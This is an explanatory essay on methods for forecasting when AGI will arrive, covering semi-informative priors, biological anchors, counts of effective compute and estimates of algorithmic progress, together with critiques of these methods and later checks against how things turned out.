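One slow input can keep the probability of AGI low. Suppose AGI needs both more compute and more insights than we have now, and the two requirements are independent. If compute has a 21% chance of becoming sufficient this year and insights have a 5% chance, the chance that both do is about 1%. Even unlimited compute would raise that chance only to 5%.

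Benson-Tilsen made a related point about the expected drop after 2030, asking Demski, "Why no smear?" Demski seemed to be concentrating his probability on AI needing only one or two more orders of magnitude of compute. Benson-Tilsen wanted to know why he hadn't spread it over different amounts of missing algorithmic work, from a tiny bit of tweaking to a big chunk. With that spread, failing to reach superintelligence by 2030 should lower a forecaster's expectations gradually rather than suddenly make them think it could take decades.

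Demski replied that the sudden part of the drop comes from money, talent and other resources drying up. His beliefs about how many orders of magnitude the current approach needs would change more continuously, though he thought this change would also lower the yearly chance significantly.

That is a reasonable answer for compute, but compute accounts for only a small part of his forecast. He gives a figure of at most 10% for a 568-fold increase in compute alone, which is about 2.75 orders of magnitude. To match that figure, a log-uniform prior would need a bound at least 27 orders of magnitude away, nearly twice as far as 10⁴¹ is in the example. Most of his forecast comes from better training methods and automated research, so progress in those would also have to slow for the total to plummet after 2030. Progress on methods that researchers can test only in large experiments probably would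 slow, but progress on ideas that mainly take years of thought might not.

### Counting failures instead of distance

Tom Davidson tried to forecast AGI without estimating how much progress remains. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI is usually said to have begun as a research field. Each year this person learns how much time, research and compute have gone into AI, and that AGI does not exist yet. Davidson asked what probability this person could reasonably assign, at the end of 2020, to AGI arriving by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost than a human, which is a stricter standard than matching a capable human.

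He began with a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for estimating whether the sun will rise tomorrow. It treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, with every value of that chance equally likely at the start. After *n* failures and no successes, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(*n* + 2). After 64 years without AGI, the chance of success is 1/66 for the next year and about 20% by 2036.

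Davidson rejected this result because of what the same rule implies about 1956. Researchers would have had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, since the chance of success within ten years becomes 99% if each month counts as a trial. He therefore replaced the 2 with an adjustable number, *m*:

chance of success on the next trial = 1/(*m* + *n*).

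The chance of success on the first trial is 1/*m*. Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior, because a forecaster chooses *m* by looking at how long comparable projects have taken. If *m* is 300, the chance of success within the first 299 trials is 50%.

The chance that any one trial fails is (*m* + *n* − 1)/(*m* + *n*). Multiplying this fraction for *t* trials in a row cancels nearly everything, and the chance of at least one success is

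*t* / (*m* + *n* + *t* − 1).

With *m* = 300, 64 failed years and 16 years to go, that is 16/379, or 4.2%.

### Choosing the first chance

Davidson preferred a first-trial probability between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, counting each calendar year as a trial, with 1 in 300 as his central estimate. He gave most weight to ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build. His 11 successful examples took a median of 75 years, but he adjusted for the failures that this list leaves out. He also considered how often technology has transformed work and society, which suggested a chance below 1 in 130. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year, but he doubted that proving a conjecture is much like building AGI. He considered all of these arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by at least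 a factor of three.

The first-trial chance matters more than any other input and also determines how much past failures lower the yearly chance. Under Laplace's rule, 64 years of failure cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66. If the first chance is 1/300, they cut it only to 1/364, because someone who expected the project to take centuries should not be very surprised by 64 years of failure. Davidson concluded that past failure alone could not justify a chance much below 5% for AGI by 2036. A lower estimate would have to rest mainly on a belief that AGI was always likely to take hundreds or thousands of years.

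The formula can also weight failures differently. If each failure counts double, the next trial's chance of success is 1/(*m* + 2*n*). With a chance of 1/100 on the first trial, this lowers the estimate for 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4%. Davidson thought both weightings were plausible.

The count could also begin long before 1956, on the grounds that people have always tried to automate their work. Davidson gave ancient years much less weight than modern ones because technology advanced much more slowly then. When he weighted the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, the whole period before 1956 was worth only 139 to 220 modern years, and his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 fell from 4.2% to about 3%. Counting every year since 5000 BC as a full trial would reduce it to about 0.2%.

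### Choosing what counts as a trial

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort. Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the compute used for the largest training run. These definitions produce more trials when the field grows faster. He estimated that the number of AI researchers was growing by about 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for research in the United States as a whole. For compute, he expected the price to fall a hundredfold between 2020 and 2036, and considered cases in which spending on the largest run reached $100 million or $100 billion. He got these probabilities of AGI by 2036:

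| Definition of a trial | Low first chance | Central | High | High, counting failures only from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more compute in the largest run | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The last column starts in 2000 because that was roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable. If AGI was impossible without that much power, earlier failures should hardly reduce the estimate.

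Davidson then combined the versions, giving less weight to those that had made AGI by 2020 seem likely. For example, someone who starts with equal confidence in first-year chances of AGI of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 should end up with only 7% confidence in the highest, and their estimate for 2036 falls from 9.5% to 5.4%. After including a small initial chance that AGI is impossible, Davidson's overall estimate was 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%).

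### Priors that rise, stay level or fall

Davidson's compute version treats each fixed percentage increase in compute as one trial, much as a log-uniform prior does. But each failure makes the next trial less likely to succeed, so the chance of success per order of magnitude falls as compute grows. That chance stays constant under the power law and rises under a bounded log-uniform prior.

Davidson's formula also works badly with bounds. If each order of magnitude counts as a trial, and a forecaster is 90% sure that AGI needs between 10²⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOP, the formula can put 90% of the probability below 10⁴⁰ only by putting more than half below 10²³, because it leaves so much for very large amounts. He therefore recommended a log-uniform prior for anyone with a bound they trust. One that ran from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, with 20% set aside for larger amounts, gave a 15% chance of AGI by 2036 if spending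 on the largest training run reached $100 million, and 29% if it reached $100 billion.

The lower of these spending levels implied that the largest run in 2036 would use about 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest run has already used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the earlier example assumed, developers have covered nearly all of the range up to that level about ten years early. In that case, AGI has not arrived within the range they covered, so the probability that the prior assigned to that range no longer counts toward a future arrival.

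Davidson expected his framework to overestimate the near-term chance of AGI because it left out all evidence about what AI systems could do. He suggested correcting for this by assuming that AGI would not arrive by 2025, which reduced his central estimate for 2036 from 8.0% to 4.6%. The 4.6% figure still relies on his compute projections from around 2020. Faster growth in compute would mean more failed trials so far, which lowers the chance of success per trial, but it could also mean many more trials by 2036.

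## Placing the finish line in training compute

Counting the remaining orders of magnitude of compute requires an endpoint. Forecasters have usually taken it from biology, because the human brain is the only known example of general intelligence and evolution is the only process known to have produced it.

### From the speed of a brain to the cost of training

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). He estimated how much computation the retina does, scaled the result up to the whole brain, and arrived at 10¹³ operations per second. He projected that supercomputers would reach this speed by about 2010 and that human-level AI would arrive around then. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, dates the hardware to 2008 and credits Moravec with predicting it almost exactly, but Japan's Earth Simulator had already reached about 3.6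 × 10¹³ FLOP per second in 2002. By 2020 a single A100 chip was more than ten times as fast as Moravec's estimate for the brain, and human-level AI still had not arrived.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ calculations per second, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029. He thought the software would come from studying the brain in increasing detail, so his date depended on more than hardware.

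Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how fast a computer has to run to do what an adult brain does. Their estimates leave out the compute needed to find the right program, which for a neural network means training it. GPT-3 needs roughly 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce one fragment of text, but OpenAI used nearly a trillion times that amount to train it.

### Cotra's six anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute developers would need to train "transformative AI" (TAI) if they had only the algorithms of 2020 and a few years to work with them. TAI would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by raising economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. This is a different threshold from AGI, though Cotra thought that a single model with such effects would probably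 have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person.

Half of her six hypotheses start from the size of the brain. Cotra takes the brain to perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and assumes that an AI model would need ten times as much, because the designs of 2020 seemed cruder. Judging by the proportions of existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. She then estimates the training compute as

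*F* × *H* × *KPᵅ*,

where *F* is the FLOP the model performs per second of experience, *P* is the number of parameters, and *KPᵅ* is the number of training examples it needs. She puts α at about 0.8, and in one worked example she sets *K* to 1,700. *H* is the effective horizon, meaning how many seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. With her central values, the model needs about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ examples. If each one lasts a year, the total is about 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP.

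The horizon was Cotra's biggest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets immediate feedback, so its horizon could be about a second. But evolution selected animals for how well they learned over whole lifetimes, and training a model to learn that well might require feedback at intervals of months or years. She therefore used three versions, with median horizons of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about one year.

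Cotra's other hypotheses use different biological quantities. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra multiplied this lifetime figure by about 1,000, partly because GPT-3 had been trained on roughly a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text and was far less useful than a person.

To estimate the computation performed over the course of evolution, she assumed that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each with a nervous system like a tiny worm's that performed 10⁴ FLOP per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons appeared, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

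Under the genome hypothesis, the model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million, but a horizon of several years. Cotra doubted it because the mouse genome is about the same size. If genome size set the cost, developers could have spent a little over $2 million to train a model that picks up new video games as quickly as a person does, but nobody had trained one.

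She then adjusted all six distributions for the fact that no company had built transformative AI. She ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the largest training run of 2019, and reduced the probability of amounts up to 10²⁷, since companies could have afforded them and had good reason to try. This raised the median of the lifetime hypothesis from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Her final weights were as follows:

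| Hypothesis | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

The median of the combined distribution is around 10³⁵ FLOP. Even at an optimistic 2020 price of 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, a training run of that size would have cost about 10,000 times the annual output of the world economy.

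To get a date, Cotra projected how quickly compute would get cheaper, how much developers would spend on one training run and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the compute required. In her central projection, the price of compute halved every two and a half years. Spending on the largest run reached $1 billion in 2025 and then doubled every two years until it levelled off at 1% of US economic output. Cotra (2022) recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that this gave a probability of roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

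David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, chiefly criticized its "ecumenical" approach to combining estimates, according to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*. If the anchors were independent measurements of one quantity, combining them should give a narrower range than any of them alone. Cotra treats them as rival hypotheses, so her combined range stays very wide and its middle depends on how much she trusts each one. She acknowledged that the weights she gave them rested on intuitions that differ from person to person.

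### What twelve more orders of magnitude could build

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, approached the same distribution from the other side. Instead of choosing a kind of AI and estimating its cost, he chose an amount of compute and asked what people could build with it. In his scenario, a "Compute Fairy" makes every computer a trillion times faster in 2016, and researchers have until the end of 2020 to use the gift. In reality, DeepMind trained AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, with about 10²³ FLOP. In the scenario it has 10³⁵. Kokotajlo describes five projects:

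- *OmegaStar* is AlphaStar enlarged ten-million-fold to the size of a human brain. It trains on 30,000 different games and on predicting the text, images and video of the internet.
- *Amp(GPT-7)* is a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters. Developers link many calls to the model into "bureaucracies" that break tasks into steps, then breed the most successful bureaucracies for 50,000 generations.
- *Crystal Nights* reruns evolution in a virtual world. By Cotra's estimate it has to be a million times more efficient than the original, so Kokotajlo suggests starting with large-brained land animals and feeding those that solve puzzles.
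- *Skunkworks* searches automatically for better engineering designs, using more detailed simulations that take a million times as much compute as today's.
- *Neuromorph* simulates a roughly scanned brain neuron by neuron, fills in the missing details at random, and adjusts the setup over 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains.

Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI in this scenario at 90%, and said he would have answered 99% had he not adjusted for his own overconfidence. Cotra's distribution implies about 50%. Kokotajlo calculated that someone who answered 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040, about ten years earlier than Cotra did.

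A commenter noted an advantage of asking the question this way round. Asking how much compute a particular technology needs assumes that the technology would be a sensible use of that compute, when there may be an easier way to get the same result.

The five projects' chances of success are not independent, however, because OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both rely on existing methods becoming generally intelligent when scaled up, and could fail for the same reason. Kokotajlo is also confident largely because he cannot think of a plausible way for all the projects to fail, and he calls the exercise an intuition pump. It supports an upper limit better than it supports any particular date. A reader convinced only by Crystal Nights would have reason to put the finish line near 10³⁵ FLOP, but no reason to expect AGI at 10²⁸ or 10³⁰.

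### Whether biology can set the requirement

Yudkowsky objects to the whole family of methods. In an imagined conversation with Moravec, he argues that the date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much people understand about cognition and algorithms, and how much compute AGI takes at each level of understanding. Moravec had a good graph of the first, but he could not turn it into a date without knowing the other two.

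The amount of computation a brain uses doesn't settle how much AGI would need, because computers work so differently. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain must do many things in parallel. A chip can carry out a billion steps in sequence and can imitate parallel operations by doing them one after another, but a parallel system often can't imitate sequential ones. Yudkowsky is therefore confident that people who understood intelligence well enough could build a mind as powerful as a human's with fewer operations per second than the brain uses effectively. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum for its computations, though this bears only indirectly on how many operations a mind requires. Elsewhere in the essay, he compares the anchors to electric power, noting that the brain runs on about 20 watts but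 nobody would expect AGI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts.

The objection also applies in the other direction. Builders who understood very little might need vastly more compute than any brain has used.

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but defended the method in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, on his blog Cold Takes. On this view, the anchors spread probability over a range, and using them doesn't require believing that an AI system will resemble a brain or repeat evolution. Cotra likewise counts a hypothesis as correct if developers succeed with an amount of compute in its range, whatever method they use.

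Cotra defends the upper end well. She gives only a 10% chance that transformative AI would need more compute than evolution used. She points out that DeepMind trained AlphaStar with less computation than evolution performed in a single second. If AI developers were no more efficient than evolution, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first jellyfish-like animals with neurons. Someone who shares Benson-Tilsen's doubts about artificial evolution, or thinks that human evolution was a fluke, will put the chance above 10%. Cotra thought 25% could be reasonable but did not see how anyone could defend 50%.

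Biology provides no comparable lower limit, because a design very different from the brain might need less compute than a human brain uses over a lifetime. Cotra based her lower limit on the behaviour of companies. The defence also cannot support a median of 2050 in particular, because the median depends on weights that do not come from biology either. Yudkowsky's objection therefore seems right about the median but much weaker as a criticism of the range.

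### The forecast after six years

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, published on Astral Codex Ten in February 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander examined what had gone wrong. He wrote that forecasts by then ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s, except among people who expected the current approach to AI to fail. Cotra had moved her forecast to 2040 in 2022.

Alexander blames the error mainly on the estimate of algorithmic progress, citing a 2025 comparison by John Crox, who checked Tom Davidson's later version of the model against data from the research group Epoch AI. Cotra and Davidson had been nearly right about spending and the price of compute, but they expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, while Epoch's figure was 3. As a result, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold. Twelve orders of magnitude take almost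 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. When Crox put Epoch's numbers into Davidson's model, its estimate for AGI moved from 2043 to 2030.

The anchors mattered less than their critics expected. Alexander reports that keeping only the anchor based on a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the result, because the higher and lower anchors roughly cancel out. When effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a tenfold error in the finish line moves the date by only about a year.

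He goes further and says that recent progress rules out the short-horizon anchor. His evidence is that, according to the organization METR, AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds and were moving on to tasks that take hours. But METR measures the length of the tasks a system can finish, whereas Cotra's horizon is the length of experience behind each piece of training feedback. She had suggested that models trained on short problems might learn to handle longer ones, so success at long tasks could be evidence for the short-horizon anchor, depending on how developers trained the system.

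A larger problem with treating the corrected model as a success is that nobody has built AGI, so nobody has tested whether 10³⁵ FLOP was a good estimate of the training compute it would take with 2020's algorithms. Alexander notes that 2030 matches what people currently expect, but those expectations are also forecasts.

Some earlier critics had found the weak point. The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist argued that a complicated-looking model could depend on one or two inputs. His main example was the continued fall in the price of compute, but he also mentioned that little research lay behind the forecast for algorithms, as Cotra had acknowledged. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn expected faster progress. He also thought the forecast was too certain because the model gave important inputs a single value instead of a range. Cotra had given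 AGI less than a 10% chance of arriving by the date the typical forecaster of 2026 expected.

Yudkowsky expected AGI before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or someone would find a better approach, and Alexander thinks this reasoning has held up. But Yudkowsky also expected a new approach that no measure of algorithmic progress could capture, and Alexander saw no sign of one by early 2026. He considered the "reasoning" models of 2024 too small a change to qualify, though Demski counts them as a big pivot.

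### The largest published training runs

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, released in July of that year. That was the largest published estimate at the time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the training compute of their leading models, so outsiders can only guess how much larger the biggest runs of 2026 have been.

Grok 4's training used 500 times the computation of a human lifetime, which Cotra estimated at 10²⁴ FLOP. The absence of AGI at this scale counts heavily against a forecast of 10²⁴ FLOP, but Cotra had already added three orders of magnitude to allow for such a shortfall. Her adjusted lifetime median was still 20 times larger than the Grok 4 run, and her overall median of 10³⁵ FLOP was 8.3 orders of magnitude larger.

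Those distances are too long, because Cotra's anchors are based on the algorithms of 2020 and xAI had five more years of improvements. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, Grok 4's training was equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is beyond the adjusted lifetime median and leaves 5.9 orders of magnitude to 10³⁵. If efficiency grew by Cotra's slower factor of 1.3 a year, 7.7 would remain. At the growth rates for effective compute that go with these two estimates, developers would reach 10³⁵ in less than six years in the first case and almost fourteen in the second.

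## Counting effective compute

Cotra uses anchors to estimate the total compute that might be enough for AGI. In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner counts the orders of magnitude between two past models, considers how much better the later one was, and asks whether developers will soon achieve another increase of the same size. This method doesn't require an estimate of the total.

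The two models are GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and GPT-4, from 2023. Aschenbrenner compares GPT-2 to a preschooler, because it could string together a few plausible sentences but had trouble counting to five. He compares GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, because it could write fairly complicated code and beat most students on their exams. He attributes the improvement to more training compute, better algorithms and "unhobbling", his word for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as letting it reason step by step or giving it tools. His count, in orders of magnitude, looks like this:

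| Source of progress | GPT-2 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 to 3 |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
| Total | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |
| Unhobbling (not counted) | From raw text predictor to chatbot | From chatbot to remote co-worker |

He extends two long-running trends, in training compute and in algorithms, that each add about half an order of magnitude a year. Together they multiply effective compute by ten every year. He concludes that developers will gain roughly another factor of 100,000 by the end of 2027, and that a second jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-school student would probably produce models that outperform people with PhDs. He defines AGI as a system that could fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer, and he expects such systems to be able to automate basically all jobs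 that people can do remotely.

At one order of magnitude a year, the trends give four orders of magnitude in four years, not the five of his best guess. Most of the difference disappears if the period starts with GPT-4's release in March 2023, because the end of 2027 is almost five years later. But the second jump then takes longer than the first, which took four years. Training compute also grew at nearly twice the long-run rate between GPT-2 and GPT-4, because OpenAI went from using enough chips for a small experiment to using a whole data centre.

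A more important assumption is that each order of magnitude brings the same improvement. Aschenbrenner cites scaling laws, which describe how a model's error in predicting text falls as developers use more compute, and says the pattern has held over more than 15 orders of magnitude. That is good evidence that the error will keep falling, but it doesn't show that the step from high-school student to expert is the same size as the step from preschooler to high-school student, or that the error tracks either step. The comparison with schoolchildren is also very loose. Demski put GPT-1's writing at elementary-school level, whereas Aschenbrenner put its successor, GPT-2, at preschool level.

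Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the comparison is flawed and that his error bars are large. His main worry is that developers will run out of text. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and a large public collection of web pages contains only about 30 trillion without duplicates. Developers can reuse text, but after about 16 passes, more repetition adds almost nothing. He guesses that they will find a way around this, for example by having models practise on problems.

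### What the orders of magnitude measure

Aschenbrenner's orders of magnitude measure effective compute. Some readers have complained that he never says this, but he does in the caption of his main chart. He also notes there that the chart shows only base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training, and that it leaves out unhobbling.

A better version of the complaint is that the chart's scale measures what developers put into a model, the school levels beside it describe what the model can do, and the essay doesn't establish how one converts into the other. The scale also leaves out unhobbling, which is supposed to turn a chatbot into a co-worker and is the part of the forecast that matters most for AGI.

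Aschenbrenner offers some rough conversions into effective compute. Human raters liked a small model trained on human feedback as much as a model over 100 times larger without that training. Prompting a model to reason step by step could be worth more than a tenfold increase in effective compute on mathematics problems. Epoch AI found that tools and similar techniques were typically worth a factor of 5 to 30 on many benchmarks. METR found that the GPT-4 base model could do 5% of a set of multi-step tasks with no further training, 20% with the training it had on release, and nearly 40% with better training and tools.

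These numbers can't simply be added to the total, because each applies to a different kind of task. A model that raters like as much as one a hundred times larger isn't necessarily any better at mathematics. Aschenbrenner agrees that it is hard to measure these gains on the same scale as compute, though he thinks the two are roughly similar in size.

He expected the largest gain to come from letting models think for longer. In 2024 he estimated that GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens of reasoning, equivalent to a few minutes of a person's thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months. A researcher had found that in the board game Hex, 1.2 extra orders of magnitude of computation during play could replace one order of magnitude of training. If language models worked the same way, four orders of magnitude more thinking could replace a little over three of training, roughly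 the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

OpenAI released its first reasoning models a few months later, so he was right about where the next big improvement would come from. The size of that improvement is less clear. According to one 2025 estimate, switching to reasoning models was worth about one order of magnitude of training compute, but it made each use of the model much more expensive.

### How an algorithm becomes a multiplier

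Researchers express a better algorithm as compute by comparing how much compute the older and newer methods need to reach the same result, such as a particular error in predicting text. The older method's compute divided by the newer method's gives a multiplier. If the older method needs 10²² FLOP and the newer one needs 10²¹, the multiplier is 10, or one order of magnitude. A forecaster would then count a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP with the newer method as 10²⁶ FLOP of effective compute.

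The last step assumes that a multiplier found at one scale applies at another. It also lets forecasters project compute and algorithms independently and add them on a logarithmic scale.

Earlier research made it look reasonable to treat the two contributions as roughly equal. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) describes a survey by Katja Grace of chess, Go, physics simulations and other fields over several decades. She found that algorithms had contributed about 50 to 100% as much as hardware, but suggested treating this as optimistic, since people are more likely to notice and measure problems where progress is fast. For image recognition, Hernandez and Brown found that the compute needed to match a well-known 2012 system fell 44-fold by 2019, or about 0.23 orders of magnitude a year. Aschenbrenner relies on a later estimate for image recognition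 that is about twice that rate.

In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues analyzed several hundred published language models and estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. This is the standard figure for language models, but whether forecasters can use it depends on where the gains came from.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small language models with and without well-known improvements and compared how much compute the models needed. Most of the improvements reduced it by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements, including the switch from an older type of network, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. After adding other researchers' estimates for better data and other untested changes,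 Gundlach and colleagues could still account for less than a hundredfold gain.

The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying their individual gains gave 21.7, nearly three times the 7.9 that the researchers measured when they combined the improvements. Multiplying published gains is therefore likely to give too high an estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes and found that the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to transformers could account for most of the missing gain. LSTMs process text one token at a time. Transformers, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and which underlie today's language models, process many tokens at once during training. At a fairly high error, a transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. At a lower error, which takes more compute to reach, it was 29 times as efficient. When the researchers extrapolated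 both trends to the amount of compute typical of 2017, the advantage grew to about 77 times.

They extended the same approach to a typical training run of 2023, which used 1.3 × 10²² FLOP:

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352 |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 |
| Everything else in the count | 2.6 |
| All together | About 3,360 |

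The first two gains depend on scale and account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the decade of algorithmic progress may have given only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

The total gain of 3,360-fold is about 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with 2.83-fold a year from Ho's group. The two estimates are closer than those rates suggest, because a 22,000-fold gain over all 11 years is only about 2.5-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues also mention another analysis suggesting that Ho's group overestimated the total about tenfold, because newer models tend to be both larger and more efficient.

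The figure of 3,360 is a rough estimate. The largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so the figures for 2023 involve a very long extrapolation, and a small error in the slope of either curve would change them a lot. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to train transformers at scale than LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might have done better. But the transformer's advantage was already growing with scale within the range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, which is enough to cast doubt on using one multiplier at every scale.

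### Progress without new algorithms

A multiplier that grows with scale can make algorithms appear to improve when nobody has invented anything. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same kind of model every year, with more compute each time. The model is a transformer with a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the network for each token and is about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer at any scale. The developer's algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, even though their advantage over an ordinary transformer stays the same.

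The researchers assume that compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. Combined with the 63% figure, this implies that each tenfold increase in compute raises the multiplier over LSTMs by a factor of about 2.2, or a third of an order of magnitude. Two more orders of magnitude of compute, which Aschenbrenner considered very likely by the end of 2027, would add nearly 0.7 orders of magnitude of apparent algorithmic progress through scale alone.

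These gains are real in the sense that an LSTM would need that much more compute to match the same performance. But it is a mistake to project them forward as if they would continue without larger training runs. If money or electricity limits compute after 2030, part of the measured algorithmic progress will stop too, which makes Aschenbrenner's expectation of "this decade or bust" more plausible. Researchers may also have trouble finding the best ideas, because an algorithm that would be excellent at large scale can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

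*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the point to forecasts in which AI systems take over AI research. Many of these forecasts estimate capability by multiplying training compute by algorithmic quality. The paper rejects that formula because past algorithmic improvements have mostly favoured large training runs. It considers an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by the available compute. In that case, even a sudden, large improvement in algorithms would bring limited progress until developers had built more data centres.

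### From 2-fold to 60-fold a year

Some recent estimates of algorithmic progress are much higher than those of Gundlach and Ho, at about 6-fold a year or even 16- to 60-fold. The next table converts each rate into orders of magnitude. The last column shows how long it would take to gain the five orders of magnitude in Aschenbrenner's best guess if training compute contributed another half order of magnitude a year.

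| Improvement in algorithms per year | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to gain five in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 0.32 | 6.1 |
| 2.83-fold | 0.45 | 5.3 |
| 3-fold | 0.48 | 5.1 |
| 6-fold | 0.78 | 3.9 |
| 16-fold | 1.20 | 2.9 |
| 60-fold | 1.78 | 2.2 |

These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach and colleagues measure how efficiently a model learns to predict text. Higher figures tend to come from comparing models' benchmark scores, which also reflect better data and the training developers do after finishing the base model. A forecaster who uses a higher rate and then adds unhobbling separately will count some improvements twice.

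The top of the range is hard to believe as a lasting trend. OpenAI used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4. If the compute needed for the same result had fallen 60-fold every year, then after three and a half years one A100 chip running at its peak speed could have trained an equally good model in less than a day. Nobody has demonstrated anything close to this. The rate might still hold for a shorter time or a narrower set of abilities. If the compute needed had fallen 3-fold a year over the same period, training an equally good model would take about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-3.

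### How the forecast has held up

A June 2025 review compared Aschenbrenner's year-old forecast with public data and found that training compute was roughly on trend. xAI's Grok 3 was more than a third of an order of magnitude above the trend, and recent OpenAI and Anthropic models seemed to be somewhat below it, though the compute estimates for those models were speculative. The largest training clusters had fallen behind the forecast, with 100,000 to 150,000 chips instead of the projected 300,000.

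Grok 4 came out the following month. At Aschenbrenner's rate of half an order of magnitude a year, training compute would grow from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to about 3 × 10²⁶ by July 2025. Epoch's estimate for Grok 4 is 5 × 10²⁶, about 0.2 orders of magnitude higher. Aschenbrenner's compute forecast therefore did well for at least its first year.

The review's support for his figure on algorithms is weaker. It multiplied separate gains from better optimizers, mixtures of experts and better data to get a total gain of about 3.5 to 10 times since GPT-4, and converted this into 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year. But the conversion assumed that 15 months had passed since GPT-4's release, when 27 had. Over 27 months, the same gains amount to only about 0.25 to 0.45 orders of magnitude a year, a little below Aschenbrenner's 0.5. Multiplying the gains also ignores the overlap that Gundlach and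 colleagues measured. For unhobbling, the review estimated 0.2 to 0.9 orders of magnitude a year and described its method as heuristic.

A year later, *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded the essay's major predictions and found three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, which has little to do with counting effective compute. The prediction of AGI by 2027 has until the end of that year to come true.

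### Does capability follow the count?

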